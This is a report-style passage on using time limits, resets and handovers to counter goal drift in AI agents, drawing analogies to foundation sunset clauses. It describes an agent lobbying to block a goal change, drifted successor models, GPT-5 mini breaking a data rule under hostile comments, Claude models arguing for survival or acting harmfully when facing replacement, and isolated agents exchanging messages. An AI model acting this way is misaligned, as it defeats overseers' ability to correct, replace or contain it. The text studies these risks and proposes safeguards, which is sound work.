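Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, gives an exact definition of an agent with a limited running time. It takes *n* actions, collects *n* rewards and stops. If *V*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) is the most reward it can expect from situation *s* with *k* steps left, then

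*V*<sub>0</sub>(*s*) = 0

*V*<sub>*k*+1</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *P*(*s′*|*s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*, *s′*) + *γV*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s′*)]

Here *P* is the probability that action *a* leads to the next situation *s′*, *R* is the reward for that step, and *γ* is the discount on later rewards. The agent in effect plans backward from its last step, and rewards after that step don't count.

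Holtman doesn't propose this as a remedy for drift. He uses these agents in his proofs, and uses the same equations to let a learning agent plan in a finite amount of time. The learning agent looks *n* steps ahead again after each action, so its horizon keeps moving forward and it never reaches a last step. An agent that plans only a week ahead can therefore run for years and drift the whole time.

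A real last step could also make the handover worse. One of Holtman's simulated factories has equipment that breaks at step 10 unless the agent services it at step 3. An agent with only eight steps would have no reason to service it, and the equipment would break under its successor. Today's language models don't calculate their actions this way, but a developer who rewarded an agent only for results before its deadline might produce similar behavior.

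Holtman's main subject is closer to the problem of trustees who cancel an end date. He gives people an input terminal through which they can change an agent's goal or make it switch itself off. In one simulation, the agent runs a car factory and at first gets twice as much reward for a gasoline car as for an electric one. People plan to change the goal in favor of electric cars after the agent's sixth action. An ordinary agent with some influence over them uses part of the factory's resources to lobby for a delay, and if it has enough influence, the change never happens. Holtman then adds a term to the reward that exactly compensates the agent for any reward it loses because of the change. With this term, the agent never lobbies, however much influence it has.

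The proof applies to an idealized agent that always makes the best choice, and it assumes that the terminal works as intended. Holtman also lists ways such a safeguard could fail, such as the agent creating other agents that have no stop button. An operator who ends a run therefore also has to end every agent created during it, or the drifted goal may survive in one of them.

### Why not reset constantly?

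The fullest discussion of resets is in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and ask whether an institution run by such systems could keep its goals for millions of years. Computers can detect and correct copying errors, so the institution could store its original AI systems almost perfectly and restart them at any time.

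However, error correction protects only the stored copy. A running system has to learn facts and adapt its methods, and these changes come from processing data correctly, so there is no error to detect. In people, values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions. If the same is true of an AI system, learning could occasionally shift its goals. A goal also depends on other concepts, whose meaning may change. For instance, once half the staff work from home, it is no longer obvious whether an office's electricity use includes the power they use at home.

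Resetting a system would undo such changes, and Finnveden and colleagues call it trivial to do as often as needed. But they say that constantly resetting every system "isn't compatible with acting competently in the world." The agent would lose its experience along with its drift, so the electricity agent, if reset every morning, would never learn which buildings waste the most power.

Their solution is to let some systems gain experience while giving as much control as possible to others that have changed very little. Suppose an AI system has to work on an engineering design for months. Copies of the same system that have spent much less time on the problem would have to approve each new idea. They might not understand every detail, but they could stop anything catastrophic.

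This kind of supervision is better at catching large departures than gradual ones. A supervisor who saw the electricity agent sign a contract with a cheaper supplier might find nothing wrong, because the purchase is sensible and harmless. Only someone who compares weeks of such decisions with the original instruction could see the mistake.

Supervisors also need a way to decide what the goal requires. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original system as a judge and giving it only the information it needs to decide the case. Since even this information could bias it, the institution could start several copies and give them the evidence in different orders. If the verdicts depend on the order, they are unreliable. For a complicated goal, Finnveden and colleagues think it may be best to have one central interpreter that all other systems consult. It is easier to check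 that a system aims to follow the interpreter than that it shares an intricate set of values, and a system can ask the interpreter when it is unsure. A mistake by the interpreter would affect the whole institution, but several interpreters could check one another.

Their second remedy is for the institution to test copies of its systems repeatedly, as they learn, in simulated situations, especially dangerous ones. Resets help here too, because a system that is frequently restarted receives only short inputs, which are easier to test. But long inputs take a lot of resources to simulate, as the three acknowledge, and a system might behave badly only on those. To find out what an agent does after a month of work, a tester may have to simulate most of the month. For inputs that nobody can test in advance, the three propose closer supervision and tools for inspecting the system's internal computations.

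They also recommend majority votes among similar systems, which work well against random drift. If each of five copies has an independent 10 percent chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority has drifted is less than 1 percent. But copies of one model tend to respond to the same pressure in the same way. In the coding experiment by Saebo and colleagues, hostile comments led GPT-5 mini to break the rule about exporting full records in almost every run, so a vote among five copies would usually have gone against the rule.

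Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift with such methods. They base this on reasoning about future systems, not on experiments, and they assume an institution that has the resources for heavy supervision and whose AI systems had the right goals to begin with. An ordinary company with one agent has neither advantage. They also warn that the same methods would block changes that come from reflection and better information, which many people would want to allow. They note that frequently resetting human minds would be a severe wrong, and that AI systems might also have interests that matter morally.

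### A worked example

The effect of a time limit on drift depends heavily on the starting point of each run. In this report's own example, which uses invented numbers, a job lasts 100 days and an agent has a 1 percent chance of drifting each day. Once it has drifted, it doesn't recover unless someone resets it.

| How the agent runs | Chance it is on its goal on day 100 | Average over the 100 days |
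|---|---|---|
| One run without a limit | 37% | 63% |
| Ten-day runs that restart from the stored original | 90% | 95% |
| Ten-day runs that each continue from the last one's state | 31% | 58% |

Without a limit, the agent has a 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37 percent, chance of still being on its goal at the end. With ten-day runs that each start from the stored original, the chance falls only to 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or 90 percent, by the end of a run, and the next run starts again at 100 percent. If each run instead inherits the previous run's drift, and each of the nine handovers adds a 2 percent chance of drift, perhaps because a summary leaves out part of the goal, the final chance is 0.99<sup>100</sup> × 0.98<sup>9</sup>, or 31 percent. This is worse than having no limit because the handovers add chances to drift without removing earlier drift.

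A handover can be useful even if it sometimes passes drift to the next run. Suppose handovers add no new drift, but a drifted run has a 50 percent chance of passing its drift on. The agent then has an 83 percent chance of being on its goal on day 100. If the chance of passing drift on is 90 percent, the figure falls to 55 percent.

The example so far ignores the time an agent spends relearning its job. Suppose this takes the first two days of each run, during which the agent gets nothing useful done. If *h* is the daily rate of drift, *s* the number of days lost to learning and *T* the length of a run in days, the share of time that goes to useful work on the right goal is (*e*<sup>−*hs*</sup> − *e*<sup>−*hT*</sup>)/(*hT*). That share is now 75 percent for ten-day runs, compared with 61 percent for a single run of 100 days. It falls to 58 percent for five-day runs, which is worse than no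 limit, and to zero for two-day runs.

The best length in this case is about 21 days, which gives 81 percent. The best limit is approximately √(2*s*/*h*), so it is longer if the job is harder to learn and shorter if the agent drifts faster. If the agent drifted at only 0.1 percent a day, the best run would last about 65 days. A limit set without any idea of the drift rate could therefore easily be too short to be worth having.

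Nobody has measured such a rate for real agents, and it may not be constant. If an agent becomes more likely to drift as its context fills with its own past behavior, restarting helps more than the table indicates, because it also returns the agent to the early period when drift is less likely. If most of the drift happens early and then levels off, as it did in some short conversations, each restart puts the agent through the riskiest period again.

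### What the next run inherits

*Inherited Goal Drift* comes close to testing the third row of the table. Over 30 quarters of running the simulated investment fund, GPT-4o mini had drifted from maximizing profit toward environmental aims. The researchers gave its whole context to five newer models, each of which ran the fund for ten more quarters under the same pressure. They tested two of the five both with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

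When these models ran the fund from the beginning, none showed more than small fluctuations over 30 quarters. But after taking over from GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning adopted its drift and generally made it worse. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to identify the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to maximizing profit. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 quarters pursuing a temporary environmental goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently made a full recovery within ten quarters.

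This is strong evidence that replacing an agent isn't enough to prevent drift if its successor reads the old record. It also suggests that an agent's good behavior on a fresh start is a poor guide to how it will behave after a handover. But the handover in this experiment was unusually bad, since the successor received the complete record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Many real agents pass on only a summary or notes. These might carry less drift, or just as much if the old agent summarized its goal wrongly.

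The successors also inherited a portfolio. In the harder version, most of them invested new money in the right shares but didn't sell the environmental shares that GPT-4o mini had bought. The researchers count this as drift because the prompt explicitly told the models to use the entire budget. In the first version of the test, GPT-5 mini consistently followed the goal fully when the prompt included that requirement, but had trouble doing so when the researchers left it out. Some of the inherited drift may therefore have been confusion about what to do with a predecessor's purchases.

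One could distinguish between the two explanations by giving a fresh agent the same shares without the old messages. If the agent sold the shares, the messages would be the main problem. Clearing the context wouldn't undo the last run's share purchases or contracts, so the new run also needs instructions about what to do with the shares and contracts it inherits.

Another experiment shows that an agent's own record can make it resist a legitimate change. After a model had run the fund for profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote the original system prompt to make low emissions the goal and left the rest of the context in place. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. The models that failed to switch had followed their first goal, and the record of this seems to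 have outweighed the new instruction. So repeating the current goal at the start of a session may not be enough if the old record stays in the context.

The task also affects how much drift a successor inherits. In a simulated emergency room, the researchers told the agents to put insured patients first but pressed them to treat the sickest first instead. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed much remaining drift. The researchers think the main reason is that sorting a line of patients is simpler than managing a fund. Each of these tests used only five runs, while most of the fund tests used ten.

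### Is a short context enough?

Short runs would be a poor remedy for drift if agents drifted even when their contexts were short. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* defines commitment drift, the loss of the goal from later contexts, as a failure that gets worse even if every context is short. It proposes keeping the agent's commitments outside the model, in a store that an ordinary program consults at every step.

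The paper tests this with an agent that plays puzzle games without being told the rules. A language model proposes goals and actions, while a conventional program keeps the records and determines what the agent may treat as true. The agent never abandoned its plan when the external store was on, but did so at essentially every step that the program scored when the store was off. Even then, it didn't confuse one object with another.

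That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. When the store was off, the program scored the agent against the plan it would have stored but never showed the agent that plan, so the agent could hardly be expected to follow it. One of the three runs without the store produced no score, the main comparison used a single game, and the agent didn't complete a level in any of 52 runs.

More importantly, the experiment didn't vary the length of the context. The paper defines commitment drift as persisting in short contexts, but the results don't test this, so they aren't evidence against short runs. The paper is right, though, that a short context can also lack the goal. If an operator clears everything after ten days and a condition was stated only in the old conversation, the system will break that condition in the new run even if no one pressures it to.

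### What to erase and what to keep

Each reset has to preserve the exact wording of the original instruction, including small conditions such as "without closing any of them." The instruction should be stored where the agent can read it but not edit it, along with any authorized changes, who made them and when. Without a record of those changes, each reset would restore the original's mistakes, and people would have to correct them again every ten days.

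The operator should leave the old conversation out of the new run's context, especially the agent's own replies, which seemed to be a main source of drift in the experiments by Arike and colleagues. The operator should also leave out the agent's plans and its restatements of the goal, because the new run can make its own plan from the original instruction. The full record can be stored separately, since people may still need it to investigate what went wrong.

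Facts are harder to sort. The electricity agent's successor needs the list of offices, the meter readings and the terms of the new supply contract. It doesn't need the sentence "management cares most about cost." A manager may have said that, or the agent may have concluded it as it drifted, and the notes may not show which. Keeping the sentence may let the drift continue, but deleting it may cause the next run to ignore a real request.

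The old run shouldn't make this selection alone, since a drifted agent will tend to keep what supports its drifted goal. A person could do it, or a fresh copy of the original system could compare each note with the original instruction. Reading the notes might influence the copy too. Finnveden and colleagues mention a similar danger for systems that test others, and propose resetting the testers too if any of them raises the alarm. Here, the operator could discard the copy after it chooses the facts and start the new run from another fresh copy.

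All this takes work, and it is hardest with the agents that have learned the most. An operator whose agent has spent months learning a business will be reluctant to discard that experience, and may restart the agent on schedule with all its old notes. The drift would then continue in the new run, even though the old one ended on time.

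## Where does the comparison between foundations and AI systems fail?

People can store an AI system and restart it later, but they can't do this with a foundation's founder or first trustees. Olin set a time limit because his trustees would die and he couldn't judge the people who would replace them. He would have had much less need for an end date if he could have reappointed the same trustees every ten years, at their original age and with their original opinions. A developer can do roughly this by keeping a model's original weights.

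The philosopher William MacAskill applies this idea to governments in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies how AI could affect the long-term future. He imagines a country in which an AI system enforces the constitution. Officials reload the original system to check that later ones still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

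A reset restores less than the comparison suggests. Madison and Hamilton helped create the Constitution, while the stored AI system only learned its constitution from other people. The system is closer to a foundation's first trustee than its founder, and restoring a trustee helps only if that trustee understood and shared the founder's aim.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a way to narrow this gap. Before being stored, the system could discuss unusual cases at length with the people it will serve. It could also keep a large amount of data about them, from which to predict their views on later questions. A founder who leaves only documents can't offer this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that the people who wrote the Bible recorded too little for anyone to work out what they would have thought about the dilemmas that new technologies create.

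### Values that never change

A method that preserves a founder's aims too well leads to the opposite danger from mission drift, control by the founder's "dead hand" long after death. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could make this control almost permanent. They call this lock-in, a large drop in uncertainty about how some important feature of the long-term future will turn out.

Their thesis assumes human-level AI, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). They claim that people could then store detailed descriptions of a wide variety of values without losing any information. With enough investment, they argue, people could also build AI-run institutions that pursue those values until something outside stops them or the values require them to end. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for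 millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

The storage claim is the easiest to accept, because computers can correct copying errors. The rest of the thesis needs stronger assumptions. Developers must have solved the alignment problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Finnveden and colleagues admit that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people. But they think lock-in requires only an easier version of the problem, because the systems needn't be more intelligent than humans. The institution must also have uncontested military and economic power. It could then ban rival AI systems and use ones that are slow and expensive to check.

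No state has kept its values fixed for anything like that long, which seems to count against the thesis. Finnveden and colleagues reply that states changed because of invasions, rebellions, new technologies and the deaths of their leaders, and that an AI-run institution with no rivals could avoid most of these. MacAskill likewise says that death naturally limits how long any set of values lasts. He imagines Stalin making copies of himself to fill the Politburo, the police and the army.

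It is uncertain how much death has limited how long rulers and their ideologies last. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age, apparently because most dictators lose power for other reasons first.

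Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. They consider their arguments about storage and defense solid but are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by giving up growth and new technology. An institution that feared drift enough could even stop its AI systems from considering new philosophical ideas, though Finnveden and colleagues hope few would do this.

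A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, asked what would happen if several such institutions had conflicting values. Competition between them might keep changing which values survive. Assuming a single dominant institution avoids this objection without answering it. MacAskill's essay partly answers it by suggesting that rivals could settle into a permanent balance if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, but nobody knows whether future technology will favor defense in this way.

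MacAskill says he isn't confident about any of these developments, but he expects events this century to reduce the variance in how good the future could be by about a third, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He also thinks lock-in could begin with a short period of control, because a government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40.

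### A time limit that serves revision

If people can make values almost permanent, an end date can protect later generations from the founders instead of protecting the founders' aims. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends "explicitly temporary commitments," under which major new laws and institutions would lapse after a period such as 20 years unless reauthorized. The limit could also be an amount of computation, which might make more sense if AI systems were changing society very quickly.

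Forethought cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years." Expiry dates would suit laws on questions that people don't yet know how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have.

A more practical precedent is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent terms five years later, and brought those terms into force four years after that. According to Forethought, other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first terms were temporary. This is a single case, and Forethought chose it as an example of success, but it shows that the parties to a temporary arrangement can replace it more or less as planned.

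A time limit can preserve the original purpose or lead people to revise it, depending on what happens when the time runs out. A reset restores the original purpose, while a reauthorization clause requires living people to decide whether they still want it. An operator could use both, for example by resetting an agent every ten days and reviewing once a year whether its instructions are still right.

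A vote on whether to continue is a poor defense against drift, because a board that has drifted will vote to continue. A vote works better as a way to revise the institution if the voters are the people it affects and not its managers. But after 20 years in power, managers may be able to influence the vote, which is the danger MacAskill describes. The technology behind lock-in could help. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every change except those from chosen sources, such as democratic voting. If AI systems can enforce a constitution faithfully, they could also enforce its expiry date, which would be harder to cancel than any date Olin or Rowntree could set.

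### When the original is wrong

Resetting an AI system restores whatever aims it learned in training, including bad ones. Suppose training rewarded the electricity agent for reports that pleased managers, and it learned to make the figures look good instead of reducing electricity use. It will do this from its first day, and restarting it every ten days won't help, because each new agent will have the same fault.

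In the earlier worked example, ten-day runs from the stored original kept the agent on its goal 95 percent of the time on average. If there is a 20 percent chance that the original has the wrong goal, the expected figure falls to 76 percent, and no time limit, however short, could raise it above 80 percent.

The coding experiment by Saebo and colleagues gives a milder example of a tendency that a reset might not remove. GPT-5 mini abandoned rules that favored speed over security much more readily than rules that favored security. If this tendency comes from its training, a fresh copy has it too. A reset would remove the hostile comments from the agent's context, but the agent would be just as likely to give in if it encountered them again.

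The turnover that Olin feared also gives foundations some protection, because it removes trustees who were a poor choice from the start. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. He thinks moral progress may work the same way, in which case people could lose it by designing their successors to share their own moral views. A developer who always restores the same model gives up the correction that turnover provides.

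Finnveden and colleagues offer a reason to accept an imperfect original anyway. Some people might prefer an AI system that mostly shares their values, and never has to hand over control, to many generations of humans who each pass those values on imperfectly. This is reasonable if the error is small and its effects don't grow, but nobody can know this about a flaw they haven't found. Finding a flaw requires testing the original before anyone relies on it, and fixing it requires more training or a different model. A time limit can at most provide a convenient moment to replace the system.

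### Many copies at once

A foundation usually has one board, which can't go on making grants after the foundation closes. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and the copies may affect one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

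If agents can pass drift to one another, ending each one on schedule may not be enough. Suppose a company runs 100 agents for ten days each, with ten reaching their limit every day. An agent that drifts at a random point in its run has five days left on average. If it passes its drift to another agent every two days, it will affect two or three others before it ends, and drift will spread faster than the resets remove it. The limit would have to be shorter than four days for each drifted agent to affect fewer than one other on average.

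Shared files make this worse, because a message can influence new agents long after the agent that wrote it has stopped running. The company could instead stop all 100 agents at once, clear the shared files and restart the agents from the stored original. That would interrupt all the work, but it would leave no drifted agent to influence the new ones. The company could also keep a few copies out of contact with the rest for comparison.

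Even a complete shutdown stops only the copies that the developer controls. If the developer has published the model's weights, other people can keep running it.

### What an agent might do before its end

A closed foundation has spent its money and can do little more, apart from any grants that continue for a few years. But an AI agent's goal may concern events after its own end. The electricity agent could schedule later tasks, start another agent or write notes meant to influence its successor. Some of this would be a useful handover, but an agent that had drifted could use the same methods to further its new goal.

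Tests in which a model faces replacement provide the most direct evidence that an approaching end can change its conduct. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that some of the company's Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially if its replacement didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but Anthropic found that it behaved in worrying ways when the scenario left it none.

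This resembles trustees' reluctance to close their foundation, but the tests involved replacing a whole model. After an ordinary reset, the same weights start again, so an agent still pursuing its original goal may have little reason to resist. A drifted agent may have more reason, because the reset would remove its new goal.

Deadlines may also make agents less careful. In *BazaarBench* (2026), AI agents traded in a simulated marketplace. They agreed to 1,921 deals under deadline pressure, compared with 1,457 in an otherwise similar condition. The share of completed purchases linked to one of three problems with the seller's conduct rose from 14 to 19 percent. Under the deadline, 170 purchases had such a problem, and in 161 of them the seller had also promised the item to someone else. The share rose by about ten percentage points in two of the three markets but did not rise in the one based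 on GPT-5.5.

The deadline may not have caused the whole difference, because the agents under pressure also had sales and purchase targets that the others were not told to meet. Closing foundations face a similar combination of a target and a deadline.

A known end could also weaken cooperation. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), groups of three agents played a game for ten rounds. In each round, an agent could keep 10 points or put them into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied and shared equally. The group did best if everyone contributed, but each agent did better by keeping its points. The agents knew the number of rounds in advance, and toward the end they moved toward keeping their points. Game theory predicts this, since nobody can punish a selfish choice after the last round. But every game lasted ten rounds, so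 the results can't show how the agents would have played without a known end. The study also used old models, such as GPT-4o.

An operator might avoid these effects by not telling the agent when its run will end. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) concludes from earlier research that current models can react to explicit information about time but don't reliably take elapsed time into account. A deadline they aren't told about may therefore have little influence on them. But an agent that doesn't know when its run will end can't prepare a good handover.

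None of these experiments compared the same agent on the same long task with and without a known reset date, so they can't show whether agents that expect a reset work differently in the last days before it or try to pass a drifted goal to the next run.

### Who enforces the limit

A company that runs an AI system has more direct power over it than an attorney general has over a foundation, because the company can switch the system off. But the company profits from keeping the system running, and the company's aims can change, so a time limit that depends on its promise may not hold.

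Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks shows how such a promise can change. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic moved away from such hard commitments. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it publishes safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding.

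Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three main reasons. First, the capability levels were more ambiguous than the company had expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

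Anthropic's revision of its promise to pause looks more like an authorized change than drift. The company made the change openly, had always said the policy would change, and still says the policy is meant to reduce catastrophic risk. A critic could answer that a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and that Anthropic changed the promise before its models reached the higher levels. Both objections are fair, and we can't tell from the company's own explanation how much competition influenced the change.

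A company's promise to end its AI systems on a certain date would be about as secure as Olin's wish. The company could revise the promise, and would have commercial reasons to do so that Olin's trustees didn't have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July 2026, though the number of revisions doesn't show whether any of them weakened the policy.

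Existing end dates for models don't solve this problem. Anthropic publishes tentative retirement dates, but each is the earliest possible date. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, will retire "not sooner than February 5, 2027." The date gives customers time to prepare, but it doesn't oblige the company to stop running the model on that day or any other.

A law could bind a company whose aims had changed, but the government that enforces the law can change its aims too. Anthropic complains that policymakers have come to prioritize competitiveness and economic growth, while discussions of AI safety have made little progress at the federal level.

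### Could resets wrong an AI system?

Closing a foundation may hurt its staff and the charities it supports, but few people would say it wrongs the foundation itself. Whether resetting an AI system wrongs the system is an open question. Finnveden and colleagues warn that if AI systems have interests that count morally, an institution that constantly reset them could be a moral catastrophe.

They don't try to settle the matter. What harms an AI system could be very different from what harms a person, and they think it may be possible to design systems that resets don't harm. They add that unscrupulous people might use these methods even if doing so is unethical, so it is worth knowing whether the methods would work.

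Partly because of this uncertainty, Anthropic promised on November 4, 2025, to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences about future models, though it didn't promise to act on them. In a trial of this process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its own retirement.

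Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still talk to the model, and that the company gave it a place to publish essays after it asked for a way to share its reflections. Anthropic says it remains uncertain about the moral status of its models, and warns that the interviews are an imperfect guide to a model's preferences because the context can bias the answers.

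These commitments apply when a model is retired, which happens rarely, but not when a run ends, which may happen many times a day. Keeping the weights preserves what a reset goes back to, but not the context and notes that the reset removes. If an AI system has interests, some of them might depend on that context and those notes. An operator worried about this could store the context and notes of every run, as long as no later run read them.
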